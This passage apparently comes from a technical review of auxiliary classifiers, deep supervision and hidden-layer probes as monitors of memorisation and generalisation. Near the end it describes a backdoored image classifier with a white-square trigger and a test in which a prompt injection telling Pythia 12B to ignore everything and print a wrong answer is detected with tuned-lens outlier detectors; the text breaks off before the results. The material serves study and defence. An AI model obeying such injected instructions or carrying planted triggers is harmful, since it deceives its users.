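ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR100, and the other five datasets are smaller than CIFAR100. The gain is smallest on ImageNet, as expected of a regulariser. But the datasets also differ in difficulty and image quality, and the gain varies from 0.42 to 2.32 points among the small ones. A cleaner test would be to train on subsets of one dataset with the same type of loss throughout.

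In the ImageNet experiments of Sun and colleagues, ordinary auxiliary classifiers added 0.60 points with 18 layers, 0.38 with 50 and 0.46 with 152. The gain did not rise steadily with depth, which gives little support to the gradient explanation, at least for modern designs. The networks were all ResNets. Their layers add updates to a running activation, as a transformer's do, so gradients can pass through many layers without vanishing. Sun and colleagues note that such networks usually converge without trouble and that their designers rarely use auxiliary classifiers.

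For a ResNet with 1,202 layers on CIFAR100, the margins that Sun and colleagues report imply an accuracy of about 65.8% without auxiliary classifiers and 67.5% with them. This gain of 1.7 points is larger than in any of their shallower networks, but it is harder to interpret because the extra thousand layers lowered accuracy: an ordinary ResNet with 110 layers reached 72.3%. The added depth may have made the network harder to train or more prone to overfitting, and the paper doesn't report the training accuracy needed to distinguish the two.

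If auxiliary classifiers and dropout reduced overfitting in the same way, using both should lower error by less than the sum of their separate reductions. On CIFAR100, Sun and colleagues found that ordinary auxiliary classifiers lowered the error of a wide ResNet by 0.40 points without dropout and by 0.84 points with it. The two gains differ by 0.44 points, while the standard deviations over five runs of these networks were between 0.13 and 0.29 points. Five runs are too few to be sure that dropout increases the gain, but the results don't suggest that the two methods are interchangeable.

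### The test with wrong labels

The results with wrong labels are the hardest to reconcile with the regulariser claim. Sun and colleagues gave randomly chosen wrong labels to a fixed share of the training images in CIFAR10, which has ten classes. They then trained a 40-layer DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers directly, and tested it on correctly labelled images.

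With clean labels, the standard network reached 94.62% accuracy. The results with wrong labels are below. Two of the figures for 80% are calculated from the margins reported in the paper.

| Share of wrong training labels | Final loss only (%) | Ordinary auxiliary classifiers (%) | DKS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.07 | 80.47 | 83.73 |
| 80% | 64.68 | 64.92 | 67.19 |

A network can still learn a lot when 80% of the labels are wrong, because the correct class remains the most common label for each kind of image. On average, 20% of the cat pictures are labelled "cat" and about 9% have each of the other labels. The harm comes from memorising individual images, which a good regulariser should limit.

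Ordinary auxiliary classifiers lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when half of the labels were wrong and made almost no difference when 80% were wrong. A plausible reason is that they learn from the same wrong labels as the final output, so the early layers receive several signals to memorise each mistake. DKS did better than the standard network in both cases. Its classifiers also learn from each other's probabilities, which can spread over several classes and so weaken the effect of a wrong label.

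Sun and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that DKS behaves like a strong regulariser, and the results support this. The results are also the most direct evidence here against describing every auxiliary classifier that way, although the experiment used only one network and one dataset, and the paper doesn't report how much the accuracies varied between runs.

Together, the measurements suggest that ordinary auxiliary classifiers can reduce overfitting a little when labels are clean and data are scarce, but they don't support treating auxiliary classifiers as a general protection against memorisation. Auxiliary classifiers also slow training. Sun and colleagues' 18-layer ResNet took about 20 hours to train on ImageNet without them, about 37 hours with DKS, and almost as long as that with ordinary auxiliary classifiers. The experiments kept the number of passes through the data equal,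 so they don't show whether a standard network would have caught up given the same computing time.

### When auxiliary classifiers do harm

Auxiliary classifiers can also make the final output worse. Gao Huang and colleagues encountered this problem in 2018 when they designed MSDNet, an image classifier with early exits. According to Sun and colleagues, Huang's team found that attaching simple classifiers to the early layers of a ResNet or DenseNet lowered its performance. Early layers represent fine local detail and lack the coarse features that help classify a whole image, so a classifier there pushes them to produce coarse features too soon.

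MSDNet reduces the interference in two ways. It keeps features at several scales throughout the network, so even early classifiers have coarse features to use. It also has dense connections, which let later layers use earlier activations directly. If an auxiliary classifier distorts one layer, later layers can still use activations from the layers before it.

Sun and colleagues reproduced the harm and traced it to the design of the auxiliary classifier. They attached five designs to the same 32-layer ResNet and trained each version five times on CIFAR100.

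| Auxiliary classifier | Average error of the final output (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.97 |
| Averaging and two fully connected layers | 31.85 |
| The same with one convolutional layer added | 30.24 |
| Narrow blocks of the network's own type | 29.52 |
| Fewer blocks of the network's own type | 29.39 |
| Their full design | 29.89 |

The simplest classifier raised the error by almost two points. It had too few layers to do much processing, so the hidden layer had to separate the classes almost by itself. The classifiers of intermediate size helped most, and the full design made almost no difference. This pattern fits the formal argument that a powerful branch can do the conversion itself and so barely constrains the layers below. However, the three larger designs differ by only about half a point, so their order may not hold for other networks.

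The same thing happened on ImageNet, where simple auxiliary classifiers lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet by 1.17 points and more complex ones in the same places raised it by 0.60. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) also warns that simple classifiers on hidden layers can reduce the performance of very deep networks. Lee and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2014 but found no sign of it in their much shallower networks.

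Zhang and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in the labels. Early layers normally learn features such as colours and edges, which are useful for many tasks, and class labels push these layers to specialise too soon. Their method therefore gives hidden layers a target that doesn't depend on the classes. The training program makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by changing its colours. A small network attached to the hidden layer turns each copy into a vector z, and the loss for copy i is

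−log [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ)]

where j is the other copy of the same image, k runs over all copies in the batch except i, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the two copies of an image have similar vectors and copies of different images do not. This is called *contrastive learning*.

With this loss at the hidden layers, ResNet-50 reached 78.25% accuracy on ImageNet, almost three percentage points above both the standard network and the one with ordinary auxiliary classifiers. An 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR100 also showed the expected sign of regularisation, with a higher final training loss than the standard network (0.025 against 0.005) but a higher test accuracy (80.84% against 77.45%).

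Part of the ImageNet gain may come from training on more varied images. Zhang and colleagues also trained a standard ResNet-50 for three times as long, with larger batches and stronger alterations to the images, and it reached 77.6%, within a point of their own method's result after the shorter training.

Their evidence for a conflict between class labels and general features is also weaker than the headline gain suggests. They used networks trained on ImageNet as the starting point for two systems that locate objects in photographs. Ordinary auxiliary classifiers lowered the detection scores by 0.1 and 0.2 points, while the contrastive loss raised them by 0.9 and 0.8. The drops match their prediction, but are so small that they could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues' work also points to a different remedy, since larger auxiliary classifiers avoided the harm without any change to the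 labels.

### Auxiliary outputs in later systems

The 2014 paper by Lee, Xie and colleagues won a Test of Time award at a 2025 conference. In the slides for their talk there, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), they conclude that deep supervision regularises relatively shallow networks and relieves vanishing gradients in deeper ones. This distinction would reconcile some of the early claims, but the talk reviews existing work and adds no new training runs to test it. The distinction also fits poorly with Inception v3, a deep network in which the auxiliary classifier did not speed up early learning.

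According to the slides, the purpose of auxiliary outputs shifted after batch normalisation and ResNets gave engineers other ways to train deep networks. They stayed in use for tasks such as outlining objects in medical scans and for early exits in object detection. The slides also say that deep supervision improved YOLOv7, an object detector published in 2023, even though the network already trained well. If so, deep supervision must have benefits other than reducing vanishing gradients.

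In language models, extra outputs come in two main forms. An *early-exit loss* trains a classifier at a middle layer to predict the next token. A *multi-token prediction head* learns to predict a token further ahead, such as the one after next. After training, developers can discard the head or use it to speed up generation, with the model proposing several tokens and then checking them together.

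Early-exit losses and multi-token prediction heads differ in where their gradients enter the network. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) reserves the term "deep supervision" for losses at hidden layers and excludes networks that have several losses at the final layer. Early-exit losses meet this definition, but multi-token prediction heads do not if they all sit on top of the last shared layer. Every shared layer then receives a gradient from each head, but no gradient takes a shorter path to the early layers, so the heads cannot relieve vanishing gradients in the way GoogLeNet's designers intended its auxiliary classifiers to.

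The formal argument for intermediate concepts doesn't apply to these heads either. It holds only if the final label determines the auxiliary one, and the next token doesn't determine the token after it. Any benefit would have to come from what the shared layers learn by predicting the more distant token, such as how to represent the way a sentence will continue.

Regularisation probably matters less in language model pretraining than it did for small image collections. When a language model trains on most of its text only once, it has little chance to memorise particular passages, and its loss on each new batch is already close to its loss on unseen text. Overfitting matters more when developers later fine-tune the model for many passes over a small dataset. A gain from an auxiliary output during pretraining would therefore not be evidence that the output reduces overfitting during fine-tuning.

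Early-exit losses carry the same risk of interference as the early classifiers on ResNets, particularly when the exit is simple. A middle layer has to make its best prediction of the next token readable while preserving the information that later layers use. To measure the interference, developers would have to train the same model with and without the exit, using equal computing time, and compare the final output's loss on held-out text.

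Training an early exit into a language model for monitoring also changes the model. Its accuracy and its behaviour on harmful requests may both shift, so tests of the earlier version may not hold for the new one. A probe fitted to the finished model avoids this problem.

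## Probes as signs of memorisation and generalisation

A probe leaves the network unchanged, so researchers can use it to follow training without affecting the result. Alain and Bengio did this in 2016 and found problems and patterns that the network's loss did not reveal. Researchers later tried to use measurements from hidden layers to tell whether a network had learned general rules or memorised its training examples.

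### Probes as thermometers

Alain and Bengio trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the same classes as the network. The loss of a linear probe has no local minima in which training could get stuck, so differences between layers should not come from luck in fitting the probes. Saving the activations to disk also makes the method faster. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50 but read the saved activations of 6,000 images per second.

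Their first network was a small classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits. Before training, when its weights were still random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% over the layers. The first step that replaces negative values with zero reduced the error most. Random layers contain nothing learned about digits, but a nonlinear step can still make a pattern readable to a linear classifier, as in the example with a and b.

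Given this result, a probe's 98% accuracy on a trained network does not show that training created the information or even made it readable. To find out what training contributed, researchers need to fit the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network.

The second experiment used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would give an error rate of 0.999. Its layers form 16 blocks in four stages. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer (the output of one filter across the whole image) to a single number.

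| Part of the network | Numbers per image given to the probe | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The figure for the input is not very informative, because the probe received only one number for each colour. Later probes received more numbers, which could explain part of their advantage. However, the error fell at almost every block, by 0.63 in total between the first and the last, and 0.53 of that fall happened within stages, where the size of the probe stayed the same. Most of the improvement therefore came from the way the network transformed the image.

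Probes can also expose faults that a falling loss does not reveal. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for MNIST, which was too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained successfully, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers, even though their weights were not zero.

In their last experiment, Alain and Bengio followed Inception v3 during training to see whether its auxiliary classifier learned faster than the main output. The auxiliary classifier was slightly ahead, though they warn that this need not hold at the end of training. Its lead does not show that it helped the main output. Szegedy and colleagues had found that accuracy with and without the auxiliary classifier was almost the same until late in training.

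### Predicting the generalisation gap from hidden layers

None of these experiments measured overfitting. Calculating a probe's error on new images requires labels for those images, and anyone who has new labelled images can measure the network's generalisation gap directly. Predicting the gap from the network and its training data alone would be more useful.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tried to do this with *margins*. A margin is the distance between a training example and the boundary where the network's answer would change. They expected most examples to lie far from the boundary in a network that generalises well. Earlier work had usually measured margins at the input or the output, but Jiang and colleagues also measured them at hidden layers. Their method has five steps.

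1. *Record activations.* For each training image, take the input and the activations of three evenly spaced hidden layers.
2. *Estimate the distance to the boundary.* Let fᵢ be the network's score for the correct class and fⱼ the highest score for any other class. The distance at a layer is approximately

   (fᵢ − fⱼ) ÷ ‖∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ‖

   where the gradients ∇ measure how quickly each score changes as the activation moves. If the scores are 7 and 4, and moving the activation by one unit can close the difference by at most 6, the distance is about 0.5. Images that the network misclassifies are left out.
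3. *Correct for scale.* Add up the variances of all entries in the layer's activation and divide each distance by the square root of the total. Otherwise, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's would double the distances without changing any prediction.
4. *Summarise.* Describe the distances at each layer with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit that exclude outliers. Four layers give 20 numbers.
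5. *Fit a formula.* Take the logarithms of the 20 numbers and use linear regression on many trained networks to find the weighted sum that best predicts their generalisation gaps.

Jiang and colleagues trained 216 nine-layer networks on CIFAR10, 216 ResNets on CIFAR10 and 324 ResNets on CIFAR100, varying settings such as width, the penalty on large weights and the use of altered training images. They then fitted the formula to 90% of the networks in each group and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times. The table gives R² on the held-out networks, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average gap.

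| Measurement | Nine-layer networks, CIFAR10 | ResNets, CIFAR10 | ResNets, CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins at all four layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same without the correction for scale | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Margins at the best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Margins at the output only (an earlier method) | 0.70 | Not tested | Not tested |

Using several layers made a large difference for the ResNets on CIFAR10 but very little for those on CIFAR100, so whether a single layer is enough depends on the networks.

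These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on an unfamiliar network. Jiang and colleagues trained each combination of settings two or three times, so with a random split, most held-out networks would have had the same settings as a network used to fit the formula. They also created some of the small gaps by heavily penalising large weights, which lowered training accuracy. Low training accuracy is itself a sign of a small gap, and checking it doesn't require examining hidden layers.

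### The 2020 competition

A 2020 NeurIPS competition removed some of these advantages. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes how teams submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was meant to be higher for networks with larger gaps. The organisers trained nearly all of the networks to almost 100% training accuracy, so that programs could not infer the gap from training accuracy alone. Two networks of the same design could still differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy.

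If deeper networks in the collection tend to have larger gaps, a program that only counts layers will rank many of them correctly. To rule out this shortcut as well, the organisers grouped the networks by settings such as depth and learning rate. Within each group, they took pairs of networks and calculated the mutual information between two orderings, one by the program's number and one by the true gap. They divided this by its maximum, averaged it over the groups and kept the lowest value from any choice of settings. Counting layers scores zero because, when networks are grouped by depth, all networks in a group get the same number.

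Scores run from 0 to 100 when expressed as percentages, but they are easy to misread. If a program orders a share p of the pairs correctly in every group, its score is

100 × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

A program that is right for 75% of pairs therefore scores only about 19. Mutual information also does not depend on direction, so a program that is wrong for 75% of pairs gets the same score.

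Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplied two measurements. The *Davies–Bouldin index* compares how spread out the activations of each class are with how far apart the classes are. For classes i and j it uses the ratio

(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) ÷ Mᵢⱼ

where S is the typical distance of a class's activations from their centre and M is the distance between the two centres. A high value means that the classes overlap. The other measurement blends two training images of the same class in equal parts and records how often the network misclassifies the result. A network that has memorised individual images should make more mistakes on such blends.

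Natekar and Sharma also submitted a measure based on margins at hidden layers, calculated on blended images. It did better than the winning measure on all four tasks available before the final.

| Task | Winning measure | Margins on blended images |
|---|---|---|
| Practice: CIFAR10 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Practice: house numbers | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| Leaderboard: mixed photographs, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 |
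| Leaderboard: mixed photographs, without it | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| Final: flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| Final: pets | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| Final: clothing | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| Final: CIFAR10 | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The winning measure averaged 22.9 on the final tasks. By the formula above, its scores correspond to ordering from about 68% of pairs correctly on the clothing task to 87% on the flowers task. This is clearly better than chance, but the variation between tasks is a serious problem for using such a measure as a monitor. On CIFAR10 alone, the winning score was 0 for one network design and almost 26 for another.

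The 2018 method also looks weaker under these conditions. A simple summary of the margins, without a regression fitted to similar networks, scored 1.87 on the CIFAR10 practice networks, equivalent to ordering about 58% of pairs correctly, and 39.95 on the house-number networks. Hidden-layer margins carry information about generalisation, but how much depends strongly on which networks are compared.

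The result is also weaker evidence about middle layers than the paper's emphasis on internal representations suggests. Natekar and Sharma found that blending worked best on the input images, and they counted mistakes in the final output. Their general-purpose version of the Davies–Bouldin index used the first layer. On the practice CIFAR10 networks, moving it to the third layer from the end raised its score from 1.76 to 25.22, but they chose that layer using knowledge of the networks and data that a user with an unfamiliar network would not have.

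### Where a network memorises

A single number for the whole network cannot show which examples it has memorised, or where in the network it has done so. To study memorisation, researchers often train networks with some wrong labels, as Sun and colleagues did. If a training photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", no general rule about cats and dogs will produce that label, so a network that gives it must have memorised the image.

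In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) concluded that memorisation happens mostly in the late layers. Their main example was VGG-16, an image classifier without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, trained on CIFAR100 with half of the labels shuffled. They treated each class's activations at a layer as a cloud of points and calculated how easily flat boundaries could separate the clouds. Their measure, *manifold capacity*, extends Cover's count from single points to clouds and is higher when the classes are compact and well separated.

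Stephenson and colleagues calculated capacity for the mislabelled images using both the wrong labels from training and the correct ones. At the point in training when the network did best on new images, it grouped many of the mislabelled images by their true class, and capacity for the wrong labels was close to its theoretical minimum. By the end of training, this had reversed in the late layers, which now grouped the images by their wrong labels. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped images by their true class.

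To test whether the late layers were responsible, the researchers *rewound* one layer at a time, replacing its final weights with those from an earlier point in training. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored more than 90% of the best accuracy the network had reached on new images. The early layers' gradients stayed large until well after memorisation, so vanishing gradients had not protected those layers. Stephenson and colleagues' explanation is that images with randomly assigned labels share no features that match those labels, so the gradients from these images largely cancel at the start of training.

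In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They trained two sizes of ResNet and a small vision transformer, usually giving wrong labels to 10% of the training set, and then looked for memorisation in several ways.

They first compared the gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled images. The two groups contributed about equally to the size of the gradient, even though there were nine times as many correctly labelled images. This was true throughout the network, not just in the last layers. The two groups' gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, so learning the wrong labels worked against learning the right ones.

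Maini and colleagues then rewound single layers, as Stephenson and colleagues had, but checked whether the network still gave the memorised wrong labels. It usually still gave them when they rewound the last layers. The layers that mattered most for these labels differed between network designs and were largely the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

A stricter test reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave almost all of the wrong labels, even though the retrained layer had never seen them. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to reproduce those labels. Failure to recover the wrong labels would not show that the other layers lacked this information, because retraining might have found a different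 solution. On MNIST, for example, one layer recovered more than 70% of the wrong labels during retraining but ended below 10%.

The two studies differ in their networks and data, and also in what they measured.

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main networks | VGG-16, with checks on AlexNet and ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and an image transformer |
| Classes in the main dataset | 100 | 10 |
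| Share of wrong labels in the main results | Half | A tenth |
| Length of training | Up to 1,000 passes | 50 passes |
| Outcome checked after rewinding | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on the memorised wrong labels |

The last difference means that both results could hold in the same network. Rewinding a late layer may restore the correct answer for new images while the network still gives the wrong answer for images it memorised. The geometry measurements are also compatible with Maini and colleagues' retraining test. Early layers may preserve the details that distinguish one cat photograph from others, and late layers may turn those details into the label "dog". The wrong label would then be readable only near the end of the network, although the information needed to produce it is spread throughout.

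For a monitor, where memorisation becomes readable matters more than where it is stored. If an early layer groups an image with cats but the final output is "dog", the disagreement might be a sign of a memorised label. The result from Maini and colleagues is more relevant to removing memorisation, because it suggests that resetting the last few layers may leave the memorised labels in place.

### Small groups of neurons

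Maini and colleagues found that memorisation was concentrated in a few neurons spread over several layers. They switched off the most important neurons for an image (whole channels in convolutional layers) one by one until the network's answer changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones.

The number of neurons distinguished mislabelled from correctly labelled CIFAR10 training images with an AUROC of 0.89. Two existing methods, which track when a network learns an image or how soon it forgets one, reached 0.87 and 0.93. The neuron count is therefore not clearly more accurate, but it can be applied to a model after training. However, it requires a search for every image and is designed to check training data, so it is far from a monitor that could run on each new input.

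In a further experiment, Maini and colleagues changed training to control where memorisation occurs. They kept some neurons always active and assigned a few of the others to each training image, switching these on only when that image appeared. After training, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. On CIFAR10, the network's accuracy in reproducing the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while its accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the newly misclassified images were unusual or ambiguous. The generalisation gap, measured against the correctly labelled training images, shrank from 20.6 points to 8.1. On MNIST and the house numbers, accuracy on new images rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

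### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues proposed *prediction depth*, a measurement for individual examples, in 2021. Maini and colleagues define it as the earliest layer at which a nearest-neighbour probe gives the example's label. The probe has no weights to train. It finds the stored examples whose activations at that layer are most similar to the new example's and takes their most common label.

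In the early and middle layers, the nearest neighbours of the cat photograph labelled "dog" are probably other cats, most of them labelled "cat". If the network has memorised the wrong label, the photograph moves close to the dogs only in the last layers, so its prediction depth is high. The prediction for an ordinary cat photograph might settle halfway through the network. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions for mislabelled examples settled in the last few layers, and concluded that early layers generalise while later layers memorise.

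Their measurement supports the first half of Stephenson and colleagues' account, that wrong labels become readable in the late layers. It cannot show that those layers store the labels, for the same reason that a linear probe cannot show which layer a network relies on. Maini and colleagues intervened on the layers, so their experiments are better evidence about storage.

High prediction depth is also an ambiguous sign of memorisation. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, links greater depth to difficult examples and difficult examples to memorisation, but notes that examples can be difficult for many reasons. A network's prediction for a blurred photograph of a cat might settle only in a late layer, even if the label is correct and the network has never seen the photograph before. An operator who treated every input with high prediction depth as memorised would therefore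 raise false alarms on hard but legitimate cases. *SoK* concludes that memorisation can be localised within a network and within the course of training, but finds no clear consensus on the specifics.

### The tunnel effect

Late layers can also make a representation less useful without memorising wrong labels. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk and colleagues fitted linear probes at successive layers of deep image classifiers. They found that the first layers made the classes linearly separable, while the remaining layers, which they called the *tunnel*, compressed the activations but added little to accuracy. The tunnel appeared early in training, and its length depended on the network's size relative to the difficulty of the task.

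Compression can discard information that isn't needed to separate the training classes. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may lose the details that separate breeds, so a probe for breeds might do better before the tunnel than after it. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel reduced performance on data unlike the training set. The last layer may therefore be a poor place for a probe that has to work under distribution shift, even if it gives the best score on familiar data.

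Later work showed that the effect is not universal. Harun and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, varied the network design, image resolution, training data and alterations to the images. They found that training on high-resolution images with many classes greatly reduced the compression, and they warned against drawing broad conclusions from small datasets. Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 results fit this finding, because that network had learned 1,000 classes from large images and its probe error was still falling at the last block.

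### From image classifiers to language models

These results come from image classifiers that are small by current standards, and they may not hold for language models, where memorisation covers more than learning wrong labels. A language model may also memorise a fact or reproduce a passage from its training text. Memorisation is usually desirable for facts such as a country's capital, but not for someone's private address. A probe that detects one kind of memorisation may miss the others.

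The closest counterpart to the experiments with wrong labels is *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a study of 12 language classification tasks. The researchers changed some of the labels and trained transformers to memorise them. The layers where memorisation occurred depended on the task, so a rule such as "look in the last few layers" is unreliable even for text classifiers. The paper also suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed because they used different set-ups and definitions, as the comparison between Stephenson and Maini illustrates. Because its tasks have a fixed set of labels, the paper does not establish where a language model stores passages it can repeat word for word.

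Methods that predict the generalisation gap are harder to transfer to large language models. The regression in the 2018 margin method needs dozens or hundreds of trained networks with known gaps, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Developers can also measure the loss on held-out text directly, so they have less need to predict it. A model with a small gap on text like its training data may still fail on an unfamiliar kind of request. Neither the margin experiments nor the competition tested for this.

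The more general lessons from the image experiments are easier to apply. An untrained copy of a language model still gives a baseline for what a probe can read before the model has learned anything. Choosing the best layer for a probe still requires testing on the task at hand, including on examples unlike those used to fit the probe.

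## Layer-by-layer predictions during a single run

By the time the network answers, a prediction from each layer is available. Comparing these predictions requires no correct label, so an operator could do it for every new input. The comparison could serve as a monitor if the layers' predictions differed more often when the final answer is wrong or the input is abnormal.

### Five exits on one photograph

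Suppose an image classifier has five exits, the last of which is its normal output. It receives a photograph of a dog and produces these probabilities.

| Exit | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction | Distance from exit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Cat | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Dog | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Dog | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Fox | 0.50 |
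| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | Fox | 0 |

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between an exit's probabilities and the final ones. For exit 2 it is 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.20. The distances add up to 3.90, out of a possible 8. On another photograph, the network might give "fox" the highest probability at every exit and finish with the same 75% confidence, but its distances would add up to only 1.40. The sum therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same final confidence.

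However, the sequence doesn't show which exit is right. If the photograph had shown a fox, the same numbers would mean the network had corrected an early mistake. A system that stops at the first exit with at least 60% confidence would answer "dog", and one that requires 70% would answer "fox".

Agreement among the five predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the exits are not independent and an early mistake can persist through all of them. A late change in the prediction may mean that later layers picked up a misleading detail, that the input was hard, or that the early classifiers were too simple to decode the information in their layers.

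### Correct answers that later layers lose

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) measured how often a network is right at an early exit but wrong at the end. They added six internal classifiers to each of four standard image classifiers, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation. Each internal classifier shrinks the layer's output and then applies one fully connected layer. They froze the original network in one version of the experiment, which makes the added classifiers probes, and trained everything together in the other.

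Kaya and colleagues' most detailed results are for a frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network classified 59% of the test images correctly. For another 16%, at least one internal classifier was right but the final output was wrong, so about two-fifths of the network's errors followed a correct earlier prediction. The final output was the only correct prediction for just 4% of the images. Across the networks they tested, they report that a correct internal prediction was followed by a wrong final output on 14% of images in Tiny ImageNet, 13% in CIFAR100 and 4% in CIFAR10.

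These figures are partly due to chance. An image counts as lost if any of six internal predictions was right, so a network whose predictions switch between two similar dog breeds has several chances to produce the correct one. The paper doesn't estimate how many images would qualify by chance.

The lost answers are also hard to recover without knowing the labels. A perfect rule for choosing among the exits would have raised VGG-16's accuracy from 58.6% to 75%, but stopping at the first confident exit raised it to 60.4% at best. The correct predictions that the network later lost had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the stopping rule usually passed over them.

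Disagreement may be more useful as a warning. Kaya and colleagues added up the distances between the final output and each internal prediction, as in the example, and standardised the total using the training images. This *confusion score* averaged −0.29 when the network's final prediction was correct and 0.71 when it was wrong, which differ by more than one standard deviation. The network's final confidence averaged 0.93 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones, which differ by less than one standard deviation.

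They also counted the errors that looked safer than the average correct prediction. Of the 4,135 errors, 228 (5.5%) looked safer by the confusion score and 980 (24%) by final confidence. This comparison favours the confusion score but leaves out false alarms. A threshold set at the average of the correct predictions also flags the correct predictions on the wrong side of it, and their share may differ between the two signals. Comparing true positive rates at equal false positive rates would be fairer.

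A sharper late change appeared in a network with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The network almost always answered "dog" when an image contained a small white square in one corner. On these images, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final output. Stopping at the first internal classifier to reach 80% confidence restored accuracy to 84%. An attacker who expected this defence might be able to plant the behaviour in earlier layers, but the experiment didn't test this.

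### Reading the next token early

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, and the tuned lens both give a language model's prediction at each layer. Let W be the matrix of the output layer and "norm" the rescaling step just before it. The model's final scores for the next token, and the two lenses' estimates of them at layer k, are

final scores = W · norm(hₖ + all later updates)

logit lens = W · norm(hₖ)

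tuned lens = W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

where Aₖ and bₖ are the tuned lens's trained translator for layer k.

A simplified example without the rescaling step shows how the logit lens can mislead. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no", and their scores are the first and second entries of the final activation. At layer 10 the activation is (1, 4), so the logit lens predicts "no". But if the later layers add about (5, 0) to every input, the final activation is about (6, 4), and the model answers "yes". Setting bₖ to (5, 0) corrects the readout. If layer 10 also stored the two entries in the opposite order, the matrix Aₖ could swap them back.

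Real models have both problems. Representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next, according to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable logit-lens predictions before layer 21. In two other models, the logit lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the last token the model had read.

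They also measured *bias*, the extent to which a lens favours certain tokens on average over many texts. The logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits. A monitor that treated each change between layers as a change in the model's prediction would therefore often be detecting the lens's bias instead.

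The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. It also kept working after some changes to the model. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, a lens fitted to LLaMA worked almost as well as one fitted to Vicuna itself. This is useful for monitoring because developers update their models often.

However, a lens can make better predictions at early layers without decoding anything there. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the two lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant bₖ, which is the same for every input and so reflects only which tokens are generally likely.

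### Detecting injected instructions

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the sequence of predictions could reveal a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker inserts into text the model reads. They gave Pythia 12B, a 2023 model, multiple-choice questions with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the probability the tuned lens assigned to each answer.

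They then fitted standard outlier detectors to the sequences from normal prompts, without any examples of attacks. The table gives the AUROC for one of these detectors with each lens. The comparison method measures how far a prompt's activation at a single middle layer is from the activations of normal prompts.

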